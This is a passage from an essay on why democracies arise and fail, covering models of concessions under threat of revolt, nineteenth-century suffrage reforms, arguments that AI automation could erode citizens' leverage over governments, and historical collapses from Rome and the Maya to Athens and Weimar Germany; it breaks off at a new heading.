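| The elites hand over everything, now and in every later dangerous year | 100 in dangerous years, 30 in the others | 803 |
| The elites grant the vote, and voters transfer 20 a year | 50 a year | 1,000 |
| The masses revolt | 50 a year | 1,000 |

In the earlier example, a reform failed because the ruler could not credibly promise to leave the courts alone. Here the same commitment problem forces the ruler to reform.

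Elites are less likely to share power if revolt threatens them often. If the masses could revolt in more than about one year in four, payments in the dangerous years alone would be worth over 1,000, and the elites could make a believable offer without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote although their labour movements were weaker. They suggest something similar for South Korea and Taiwan, where governments that feared communism gave land to farmers around 1950 and then ruled without democracy for decades.

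In the original model a revolt always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds half the time and that failure leaves the masses with nothing. Its value falls to 500, less than the 600 they already have, so the elites concede nothing at all. With these incomes the threat is credible only if

chance of success × 50 > 30,

which means a chance above 60%.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that elites can never take the vote back, arguing that it is hard to exclude people again once parties have formed. In France, however, the revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, and elites took the vote back from 2.8 million men in 1850 through new restrictions. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

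### Unrest and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example. In 1831, when the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced a bill to extend the vote, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But politicians may say such things to win over nervous colleagues, so the speech is weak evidence of their motives.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) test whether unrest changed votes. During the Swing riots, from August 1830 to the spring of 1831, English farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Most of the riots took place between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform, because Grey's reform bill had passed the House of Commons by only 302 votes to 301 and he needed a larger majority.

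Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Pro-reform candidates gained more where there had been more riots nearby. In the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains since 1830. Riots might have broken out mainly in places that were already turning towards reform, so the researchers also predicted the number of riots from travel time to the Kent village from which the unrest had spread along the roads. With this method, the estimated effect was large enough to explain the whole gain. They also checked that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before the worst of them.

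The labourers got nothing from the act, which gave the vote to men with fairly valuable property. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform cannot serve as a commitment to the poor if it leaves them a minority of voters. The act looks more like an attempt to keep the middle class from siding with the poor, which the model could represent only with a third group. Grey's party, the Whigs, had also wanted limited reform for years, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

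Members of Parliament seem to have responded to different pressures than the voters did. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the reform bill's one-vote victory in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part, and some members had a selfish reason to vote for the bill because their counties would gain seats. Violence in the towns had some influence, but the researchers detected none from violence in the countryside.

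The next large reform, in 1867, fits the model better. It followed riots in London's Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War accounts for some of the increase. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats brought early concessions elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

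Fear does not explain every extension of the vote. For example, the men who gave New Zealand's women the vote in 1893 did not expect an armed uprising. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all contributed, especially to votes for women, and that the evidence from the United States is mixed. *Political exchange and the voting franchise* describes a friendlier route, in which those in power trade the vote for help in securing goods that everyone uses. For instance, a town's property owners might give the vote to neighbours who would otherwise refuse to pay for drains.

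Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, and they still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But private guns are a poor measure of the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, which depends more on how many people can act at the same time.

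### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have often feared foreign armies more than their own subjects, and for about a century they needed enormous numbers of men to fight those armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) traced the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let states move and feed mass armies in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. The French Revolution made little difference to how many men states mobilised.

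These findings concern the size of armies. For armies to explain democracy, soldiers must also have gained political rights in return for their service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues studied the military origins of democracy and found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. This fits the idea of a bargain, since a government most needs its conscripts' cooperation when it is asking them to risk their lives.

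Several great powers fit the pattern badly. Austria-Hungary, France and Russia copied Prussia's system of universal military service between 1868 and 1874, while Britain and the United States kept small professional armies, according to an account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). Russia had conscription for more than thirty years before it elected a national parliament, and Britain gave most working men the vote without conscripting them.

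Voting rights have also outlasted the draft. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from young men afterward. A right can evidently survive the loss of one reason for granting it. But both governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases are weaker evidence of what would happen if governments lost every reason for granting the vote at once.

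### Councils, taxes and information

The political scientist David Stasavage, who also co-wrote the study of mass armies, finds in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that rulers needed their subjects' cooperation long before such armies existed. According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, early rulers often had few officials. They did not know how much their subjects produced and could not collect taxes without help, and people who disliked their demands could sometimes move away. These rulers therefore had to call councils and ask for consent. In a sample of 186 societies studied by anthropologists, more than half had local councils and about a third had central ones. The kings of Mari, an ancient state on what is now the border between Syria and Iraq, negotiated taxes with town councils. Among the Huron of North America, the confederacy's council could not bind its member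 tribes.

Councils lost influence where rulers found another way to get the information they needed. Writing, geometry and accounting allowed officials to assess a harvest without asking the farmers' representatives. About two thousand years ago, Han China had one official for every 440 people, unusually many for the time, and its emperors governed without assemblies. A conqueror could also inherit a bureaucracy. Arab rulers had traditionally consulted their followers, but after they conquered Iraq they took over a working Persian administration and soon needed councils much less. In Prussia, Frederick William used a permanent army to reduce his need for councils.

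AI could give rulers the same kind of advantage that scribes and surveyors once did. Yet modern democracies already know far more about their citizens than any Chinese emperor knew about his subjects. Stasavage's explanation is that people have a better chance of controlling their government if they were used to choosing it before it acquired a large bureaucracy, as in the United States. Germany and Japan became lasting democracies even though the bureaucracy came first, but in both cases it took a crushing military defeat.

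### How automation could remove people's leverage

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to argue that automation would probably be bad for democracy. He first explained why industry had helped it. In farming societies the elites' wealth was mostly land, which voters could easily divide among themselves. A car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can build the next one in another country, so industrial elites had less to fear from voters. They also gained from tax-funded schools, which supplied better workers. Refusing reform also became riskier, because workers crowded into cities could organise, armies needed them, and a strike could stop production far beyond one factory.

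Full automation would weaken the masses' side of each of these bargains.

| What rulers have needed | How people could withhold it | What full automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Work | By striking | The machines would keep running |
| Soldiers and police | By refusing to serve, or to fire on a crowd | Automated weapons would obey whoever controlled them |
| Taxes | By evading them or leaving the country | Most revenue would come from whoever owned the machines |
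| Information | By refusing to cooperate with officials | Sensors and records would replace much local knowledge |

Garfinkel thinks elites would also have more to lose from democracy. If most people lived on welfare and a few lived on investments, voters might demand far more redistribution. They could also get it with less disruption, and it would be harder to argue that the rich had earned their wealth. He is not very confident in the theory, which leaves out culture and fails to explain many historical cases.

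Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports the first half of this argument only in part, because automation could also leave people with less to lose by revolting. In the earlier example, if the masses' income falls from 30 to 10, their present position is worth only 200, so a revolt with an even chance of success, worth 500, is attractive again. Automated policing would have to push the chance of success below 20% to remove the threat. The study of Chinese police purchases described earlier suggests that technology can already make protest less likely, but nobody knows how large this effect could become.

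People with no income would have a reason to revolt at almost any odds. With a 10% chance of success, a revolt would be worth 100 to them, the same as an income of 5 a year. The elites could easily match that with occasional payments, without giving anyone a vote. Von Knebel describes a similar future, in which rulers who no longer need their people still provide basic services, much as the Gulf monarchies do, and suggests that these might be the most stable autocracies.

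An existing democracy starts from a better position because its elites would have to take the vote back, which the model assumes they cannot do. If they could do it without provoking a revolt, they would save the transfer of 20 a year, worth 400 in total. They would therefore try only if they expected to lose less than 400 in the attempt. Independent courts, rival factions and officers who refuse illegal orders all increase that expected loss, and AI could reduce it by replacing some of the people whose help a coup requires.

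Von Knebel's review similarly distinguishes why democracies arise from why they last. It concludes that the greatest threats are the loss of demand for labour and rising inequality, while automated armies and cheaper repression contribute. It also mentions some limits to these threats. Companies that develop AI still compete for scarce engineers, although a ruler could satisfy a few thousand engineers without consulting anyone else. Wars would still cost money, so taxpayers might keep some influence. Groups outside the state may also acquire autonomous drones.

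The review treats growing equality as one cause of democracy, because elites have less to fear from voters who are nearly as rich as they are. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, inequality makes revolt more attractive and can force elites to share power. Both effects are plausible, so it is hard to predict whether elites in an unequal automated society would share power. If police could prevent revolt, the elites would still fear poorer voters but not an uprising, and would have strong reason to resist democracy.

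*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even without a dictator, while parliaments and ministries carry on as before. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. As AI takes over these roles, governments could gradually become less responsive to citizens without anyone planning it. Goldstein and Salib quote the paper's prediction that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people from starving, but doubt that it would preserve people's influence, because AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions.

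### Would votes be leverage enough?

Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates voters. People do not want to starve, and democracies have long responded to hardship with taxes and transfers. If AI displaced most workers, the majority would demand redistribution, not just a poor minority. Those who received the money would also be the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to produce what people want. Even if one firm owned all the AI, the majority could tax it, regulate it or take it over.

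This reply has force because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, so elections give people power that does not depend on their being useful. But like their argument about public goods, it assumes that governments will obey election results, which Garfinkel and Kulveit and colleagues doubt. At present, a president who wants to ignore a defeat needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants to go along with him. Their ability to refuse protects elections even if most voters can do nothing but vote, and automation could remove that protection too.

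Goldstein and Salib's second reply concerns rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and so have little need to tax their people. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose analysis the argument relies on, used the term only for states whose rents come mainly from abroad and take few citizens to produce. In an economy full of privately owned AI, by contrast, the government would have to tax the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

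Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but a government may not need foreign income to become independent of its people. The Gulf rulers could ignore public opinion because they could get money without most people's cooperation, and a domestic data centre with a few hundred employees might give a government the same freedom. An owner also cannot withhold a data centre as effectively as workers can withhold their labour. Police can occupy the building and perhaps keep the machines running, but they cannot take over an electrician's skills. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that voters could easily expropriate a single AI company. If the government can take a company's machines that easily, the company gains little leverage by threatening to stop paying taxes.

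The owners' leverage would protect the public only if much of the public owned AI. If five companies owned nearly all of it, the government would depend on those companies. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely, but voters would have to secure that redistribution, so the argument again relies on effective elections. A country could avoid this circularity by giving citizens shares before the citizens lost their economic importance. Even then, millions of small shareholders might find it hard to act together or to stop the machines.

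Norway's government controls great oil wealth and still answers to voters. However, Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. Its example shows that an established democracy can survive a large income from natural resources, but not what would happen to a government that did not need workers.

Two of their other arguments do not depend on elections. One is that rulers may come to fear their citizens more. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that new technology could make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Such weapons might restore the threat of revolt, but being destructive does not by itself make a threat credible. In the worked example, a revolt that destroyed 80% of income would leave the masses with 20 a year, less than the 30 they have now, so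 the elites could reasonably expect them not to revolt. A weapon that a dozen people can use also gives power to the most reckless dozen rather than to the majority. A government might respond with intensive surveillance, which Bostrom discusses as a remedy, instead of concessions.

The other argument is that people may keep valuable work. Even if AI could do every job better, its time might be too valuable to spend on all of them, and some customers will prefer a human nurse or musician. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could still collapse if people and AI systems competed for the same scarce resources, such as energy. If wages held up, the government would still have a reason to care about its taxpayers. But the state does not necessarily depend on every well-paid worker, since a strike by concert pianists, for example, would not endanger its revenue or its army.

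They also suggest that AI systems with goals of their own might take over the people's role in the bargain. A ruler who relied on such systems would have to keep them satisfied, and systems with little wealth might want taxes and transfers. This could restrain the ruler, but the systems would be bargaining for themselves, so people would benefit only if they happened to want the same things as the systems.

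### A state that is too strong or too weak

Most of this dispute is about governments that become too powerful, but AI could also make them too weak to protect anyone's rights. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers both dangers, starting from Acemoglu and Robinson's later idea that liberty exists only in a "narrow corridor". The state must be strong enough to enforce the law, and society must be strong enough to restrain the state. On one side of the corridor is the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, and on the other is the absent Leviathan, a state that cannot keep order. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if each keeps up with the other.

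AI could strengthen the state by making society more legible, meaning easier for officials to measure and therefore control. A tax office or police force could follow millions of people in real time. AI could also replace the judgement of individual officials. A clerk who thinks an eviction order is cruel can delay it or look for an exception, but an automated system could carry out every such order the day it arrived.

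Technology also affects how well people can resist their rulers. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Sam van Noort, who argued that factory employment helps democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen for decades in most rich countries, and nearly all of them still hold competitive elections. That is mildly reassuring, but most people who left factories found other jobs, and they might not be able to under full automation.

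The opposite danger arises if powerful AI spreads quickly among companies, criminals and private groups while the government adapts slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) imagines this happening in the United States. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and people who can afford it buy their schooling and security from private firms. Eventually the world divides into police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with efficient digital governments like Estonia's.

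The essay's main precedent is ride-hailing. In about five years, apps such as Uber cut taxis' share of trips in New York from roughly 90% to 10%, and the companies' own ratings took over much of the work of public licensing. But in 2018 New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers, so the city had been slow to regulate but had not lost the power to do so. The rest of the essay is a scenario rather than evidence. Its author, Samuel Hammond, also co-wrote the corridor paper, so the two are not independent.

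The corridor account complicates the hope that citizens could use new technology to hold their rulers in check. Drones that make a president afraid to cancel an election could also allow a militia to ignore the result. Liberal institutions need a state that can count the votes, remove the loser from office and protect an unpopular minority from its neighbours. But the account gives little guidance on how much AI a government should have. Bullock and colleagues say that the right balance differs between societies, and a country may be able to locate the edge of the corridor only after crossing it.

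They also expect AI to help people make binding promises, such as through contracts that software enforces. This could make politics fairer, but it could also remove the reason Acemoglu and Robinson gave for extending the vote. In their model, elites share power because nobody believes their promises. If the elites in the example could bind themselves to pay 20 a year, they could prevent a revolt without holding an election. The masses would get the same income but have no say in anything else, and the payments would be safe only as long as the elites could not rewrite the software.

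## Collapsed societies and failed democracies

Liberal institutions can fail because the state that upholds them collapses, or because somebody takes over a state that still works. A collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political and social complexity, as in Britain after about 410 CE, when the Roman army and tax collectors left, new coins stopped arriving and the towns emptied within a few decades. Germany's democracy ended in 1933 through a change of regime, while the ministries, courts and post offices stayed open.

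A society's collapse is evidence against the belief that societies steadily advance, but it provides little evidence about which regime suits a working state. The failure of a democracy in an intact state is direct evidence against the claim that democracies last.

### Why complexity stops paying

The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter offered the best-known general theory of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). By complexity he meant things like specialised jobs, social ranks, central control and long-distance trade. By his definition, a society collapses if it loses much of this complexity within a few decades, after having kept it for more than a generation or two. The break-up of Charlemagne's empire doesn't count, because the empire was barely established.

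Tainter argued that societies become more complex in order to solve problems. A kingdom that suffers raids builds forts, which need soldiers, who need grain, which needs tax collectors and clerks. Before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy for this came from farm labour. People tend to try the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each further layer of organisation costs more and achieves less. An invented example shows where this leads:

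| Level of complexity | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Benefit added by the last step | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 0 | 35 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | −10 | 15 |

At level 5 the society is vulnerable in two ways. Its surplus is only 15, so it cannot absorb an invasion or a famine that costs 20, which it could have done easily at level 3. It also gets the same benefit as at level 2 but pays 30 more for it. A province that broke away and governed itself more simply would be better off, and its farmers have little reason to defend the centre.

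A society could in principle stop at level 3, but new problems keep arriving, and societies usually respond by adding more organisation. Tainter thought the main way out was a new source of energy. Ancient states got it by conquering their neighbours, and modern ones have used coal, oil and nuclear power. This only postpones the problem, because returns on the new source eventually fall too.

### The Western Roman Empire

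Rome's early conquests were very profitable. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, doubled the state budget. But Rome could take a province's savings only once, and then had to garrison it for centuries. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor, the rich lands around the Mediterranean were already Roman, and later conquests such as Britain probably never covered their costs.

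From then on, the empire had to pay for emergencies out of each year's harvest. Emperors often mixed cheaper metal into the silver denarius, which they used to pay their soldiers. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 300 denarii under Domitian, who died in 96, to 400 under Septimius Severus a century later. Meanwhile, the coin's average silver content fell from 91% to 58%, so the larger salary contained about 14% less silver, even if the coins weighed the same. By the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced the denarius was less than 5% silver.

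Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had at least 27 recognised emperors and about twice as many failed claimants. It survived by making its government larger and harsher. The army grew from just over 300,000 before the crisis to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and the civil service may have doubled under the emperor Diocletian. Prices also rose steeply, and a measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century cost more than 10,000 denarii in Egypt in 338.

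Taxes rose to match, and landowners owed them even on unplanted fields. Small farmers who could not pay sold their land, fled or became tenants. In 332 the emperor Constantine bound tenants to the estates where they worked, and the state made many sons follow their fathers' occupations. In parts of North Africa, farmers had abandoned a third to a half of the land by the early fifth century. The empire restricted its subjects' freedom in an effort to survive, long before it fell.

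On Tainter's account, the higher spending bought no new provinces or better harvests and at best kept things as they were. Some subjects stopped thinking the empire was worth what they paid for it. Balkan miners joined the invading Visigoths in 378, and writers of the time reported that overtaxed people hoped for a barbarian victory. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the empire defended themselves at lower cost, and North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals.

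The eastern half of the Roman Empire had the same laws and a similar bureaucracy, yet it lasted another thousand years. Tainter points out that it had about three times the West's revenue and less than half as much northern frontier to defend. This explanation is plausible, but it means complexity alone did not bring down the West. Tainter also concedes that nobody can measure Rome's returns on complexity, because ancient states did not keep the necessary records. He infers falling returns from high taxes, debased coins and desertion, which are also the problems he wants to explain. Plague killed up to a third of the people in some areas after 165, and a simpler empire might have struggled to survive that too. *Growth and Decline* (Roman and Palmer, 2019) modelled the link between Rome's army and its coinage and concluded that only a highly centralised government could have prevented decline.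 If so, less complexity might not have saved the empire.

### The Maya cities

The Maya in and around what is now northern Guatemala never had one government over the whole region for long. Dozens of cities competed for land, allies and prestige. Their kings put up carved stone monuments that recorded their ancestors and victories, and 60% of the dated ones come from the 69 years between 687 and 756. A century later the practice had almost ended. Nineteen cities put up dated monuments in 790, twelve in 810 and three in 830.

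Tainter argues that a crowded Maya population was supporting more wars, palaces and temples without growing more food. No city could cut back alone, because less impressive buildings or a smaller army would invite attack. The Maya case therefore adds to the Roman one the possibility that competition between states makes each of them stronger for a time and still exhausts them all.

By one estimate, the population of the Maya region fell from 3 million to 450,000 in 75 years. By a more cautious estimate, it fell by a million in a century. Tikal, one of the largest cities, lost perhaps 90% of its inhabitants. Those who stayed lived among the palaces, left their rubbish in the courtyards and re-erected some of the old monuments upside down.

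But the damage was uneven. At Barton Ramie, a farming settlement in Belize, the nearby political centre failed around 830, yet 62 of the 65 house mounds in use before then stayed in use. The city of Lamanai shows no sign of collapse, and cities to the north flourished.

The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee focused on such survivals in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection of essays they edited. They argued that much of what earlier writers called collapse was reorganisation, in which people moved and changed their leaders but kept their languages and customs. Several million people speak Mayan languages today, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697.

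The objection is right about the Maya as a people but affects Tainter's argument less, because he defined collapse as a political process and accepted that art and literature could outlast it. What happened at Tikal is also hard to describe as only a reorganisation. In Rome, too, some things survived and others were lost. In *Collections* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux notes that the Church thrived after Roman rule ended in the West, while the cities and their way of life collapsed.

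### Were people better off afterwards?

Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that historians have described collapse from the point of view of the rulers, who had the most to lose. Poets mourned the destruction of Akkad, the capital of a Mesopotamian empire that fell about four thousand years ago, but people went on living there. In *The rewards of ruin*, an essay for Aeon, Kemp uses the height of skeletons as evidence of living conditions, because taller people have usually had better food and less disease as children. Kings in Bronze Age Greece were about 6 cm taller than their peasants. After the region's kingdoms fell, around 1200 BCE, men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller.

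The western Roman Empire shows the same pattern. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a post on the history blog Book and Sword, reports that heights were lowest while Rome dominated the Mediterranean and rose sharply after 400.

Taller skeletons do not prove that collapse was good for people. If war and hunger kill a third of a population, the survivors have 50% more land each, and their children may grow taller as a result. Bones from later generations also reveal little about those who died in the collapse. An oppressive state may not have caused the earlier poor health, either. Antiquity's *New study confirms that Roman urbanism was bad for health* (2025) describes research on skeletons from England which found that health declined under Roman rule only in the towns. Crowding and new diseases could explain much of that decline. Devereaux regards population and the economy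 as the decisive evidence about how ordinary people experienced the fall of Rome, since most of them left no writing.

Kemp's argument is still a useful corrective to treating a state's survival as a success. An empire can last for centuries because it is good at taking grain from farmers. But a Roman farmer could still feed his family after the empire stopped collecting taxes, whereas most people today live in cities that would run out of food within weeks if transport and electricity failed.

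### Do states grow old?

Individual collapses can suggest why states end, but not how often. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), led by Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, used survival analysis to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes with age. Scheffer and colleagues used a main sample of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and repeated the analysis on 291 societies from the Seshat databank. They left out modern states because many still exist and because such states may work differently from earlier ones.

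The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. An earlier study of 42 empires found a constant hazard, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at 200. In the larger samples, the hazard rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes that a person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, so almost nobody reaches 110, while a few states last far longer than average.

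The table compares two invented hazard rates, one constant at 0.5% a year and one that rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.8% a year over 200 years and then stays there.

| Chance of surviving | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 years | 78% | 87% |
| The first 200 years | 37% | 37% |
| Another 200 years after that | 37% | 20% |

The same number of states reach their 200th year in both cases, but age makes a state more fragile only under the rising hazard. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest that inequality, exhausted soil or growing complexity might be responsible, but they cannot test these ideas because their data do not include causes. They do have some evidence that old societies recover more slowly from shocks. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises in about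 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Scheffer said in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in Wageningen's university magazine Resource, that comparable records do not exist for most premodern states.

The larger problem is that the study combines collapses with changes of regime, and the rise in risk may come mostly from one of them. Kemp (2024), who compiled the main sample, explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that some states in it ended in full collapse, but others ended when a new dynasty took the throne in China or when Rome changed from a republic to an empire. He plans to separate the two in later versions.

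His rules for including states could also make young ones look safer than they were. He counted a state only if its institutions could work without a ruler's personal charisma, so a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might never have qualified. Including such failures would raise the hazard in the early years. Randahl, as described earlier, found the opposite pattern in modern regimes, which were in the greatest danger soon after they began. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* likewise reports earlier research in which younger states tended to be worse at raising taxes. A state and its regime can differ in age, however. France is one of the oldest states in Europe, but its present constitution dates from 1958.

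Scheffer also told Resource that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. This does not fit well with Kemp's book, which links democratic participation with resilience, according to *The people's history of collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the survival study provides almost no evidence about democracies, because Kemp's dataset leaves out city-states, and most premodern governments in which ordinary citizens voted were city-states.

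States usually formed again after a collapse. China reunified after each of its long divisions, and kingdoms with taxes, armies and written laws re-emerged in western Europe. So collapse does not refute the idea that organised government is an attractor, although the return could take centuries. But nearly all of these new states were monarchies, so they are poor evidence for a tendency towards liberal government. The Greek case is more hopeful. After the palace kingdoms fell, Greece lost writing for several centuries, and the states that eventually replaced them were small, self-governing cities, including Athens.

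### Athens

Athens was a democracy for most of the period from 508 to 322 BCE. Any adult male citizen could speak and vote in the assembly, and lotteries filled the juries, most public offices and the council that prepared the assembly's business. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Athens is the best-documented long-lived democracy before modern times, though it was not a liberal state in the modern sense.

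Twice in that period, rich Athenians overthrew the democracy, and both times it came back quickly. In 411, after a disastrous expedition to Sicily, a group called the Four Hundred took control, partly by promising that Persia would then pay for the war against Sparta. The navy refused to obey, and the Four Hundred fell within about four months. In 404 the victorious Spartans installed a council of thirty men, who killed perhaps 1,500 people. Exiled democrats seized the port the following year, and Sparta let them restore the old constitution. The democrats declared an amnesty that largely held, and nobody in Athens overthrew the democracy again for eighty years.

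Athens tended to return to democracy after losing it. The poor citizens who rowed its warships were armed, organised and necessary for the city's defence, which gave them the kind of leverage that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

That leverage did not help against Macedon, a kingdom to the north with more land and men. Its mines brought King Philip II about 1,000 talents of precious metal a year, according to the ancient historian Diodorus, while Athens took in about 400 talents a year from all sources in the 340s. Philip defeated Athens and its allies in 338 but left the democracy in place. The city then tripled its revenue and enlarged its fleet. Athens led a revolt when Philip's son Alexander died in 323, and lost the war the following year. The Macedonian general Antipater stationed troops above the port and took the vote away from every citizen who owned less than 2,000 drachmas, which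 excluded more than half of them.

Athens was rich and well governed by the standards of the time, and most of its citizens were loyal to the constitution. Its democracy fell because Macedon, a larger neighbour, could defeat the city. The historian Josiah Ober argues that Macedon grew strong partly by hiring Greek experts in war and finance, so Athens' own achievements helped its conqueror. Athenians restored their democracy several times over the next century, but usually only when one Macedonian king found it useful against another. A regime can be an attractor within a country and still disappear if that country cannot defend its independence.

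### Weimar Germany

Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, adopted its constitution in 1919 and later fell without a foreign invasion. Nearly all Germans could read, German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than scientists from any other country, and the country's chemical and electrical firms were among the best in the world.

The Weimar Republic's decline began three years before Hitler took office. In March 1930 the last government with a majority in parliament broke up over unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg then let a series of chancellors govern through Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed him to issue emergency decrees. Parliament passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, while the number of decrees rose from five to around sixty. Parliament could cancel a decree, but the president could then dissolve parliament.

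By early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. In November it fell to 33%, and many observers thought the party had passed its peak. Conservative politicians around President Hindenburg wanted Nazi votes for an authoritarian government of their own and believed they could control Hitler. Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933.

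Hitler removed the remaining limits on his power in less than six months. After a fire in the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The police arrested thousands of communists. On 23 March parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the government make laws without it. That change to the constitution needed a two-thirds majority, which Hitler obtained by keeping the communist deputies away, surrounding the chamber with armed men and making promises to the Catholic Centre Party. In July the Nazis became the only legal party.

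Most voters never chose the Nazis, who won only 44% of the vote even in March 1933, when their opponents could no longer campaign freely. But the takeover depended on educated people. Judges applied the new decrees, civil servants carried them out, and Nazi students had already won control of the national student union in 1931. Kerr's argument that industry leads to shared power because it needs skilled workers fits this case badly, since Germany had engineers and unions and still lost its democracy. Germany was much poorer than rich democracies are today, but its case still shows that technology and education are not enough to protect democracy.

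German democracy did not recover by itself either. Officers failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, and his regime ended only with military defeat. The result then depended on which army had arrived. The western zones became a democracy in 1949. The Soviet zone, where people had attended the same kinds of schools and lived through the same dictatorship, became a communist state and held its first free national election in 1990. Western Germans also contributed to their own democracy. Konrad Adenauer, their first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him, and the new constitution made it much harder to bring down a government without agreeing on its successor.

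### Europe between the wars

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo counted 26 parliamentary democracies among Europe's 28 states in 1920. By 1938, 13 of the 26, including Germany, had become dictatorships. Most of these had been democracies for only a few years, while older democracies such as Britain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed democratic through the same depression. All 13 countries, or the states that succeeded them, have held competitive elections since.

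| What opened the way back | Countries | When democracy returned for good |
|---|---|---|
| Allied victory in the Second World War | Italy, Austria, western Germany | 1945–1949 |
| The breakdown of a dictatorship at home | Greece, Portugal, Spain | 1974–1977 |
| The end of Soviet control | Poland, Bulgaria, Romania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, eastern Germany | 1989–1992 |
| The break-up of the state | Yugoslavia | Unevenly, from the 1990s |

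These recoveries are weaker evidence for an attractor than they seem today. Democracy took 12 years to return to Austria and more than 60 to return to Lithuania, so many of the people who lost it died before it came back. The recoveries were also far from independent. Nine of the 13 countries had the chance to return to democracy because of one of two events, the defeat of Germany or the retreat of the Soviet Union. If either had gone differently, the table would list far fewer countries.

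Outside powers also delayed several of these recoveries. Poles protested against communist rule in 1956, 1970 and 1980, and a Soviet invasion ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. People in both countries therefore wanted freer government long before 1989, and they got it once Moscow stopped using force to prevent it. This supports Fukuyama's claim that people resist being ruled without a say, but it also shows that a strong enough opponent can suppress that resistance for decades.

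### Hungary and the recent recoveries

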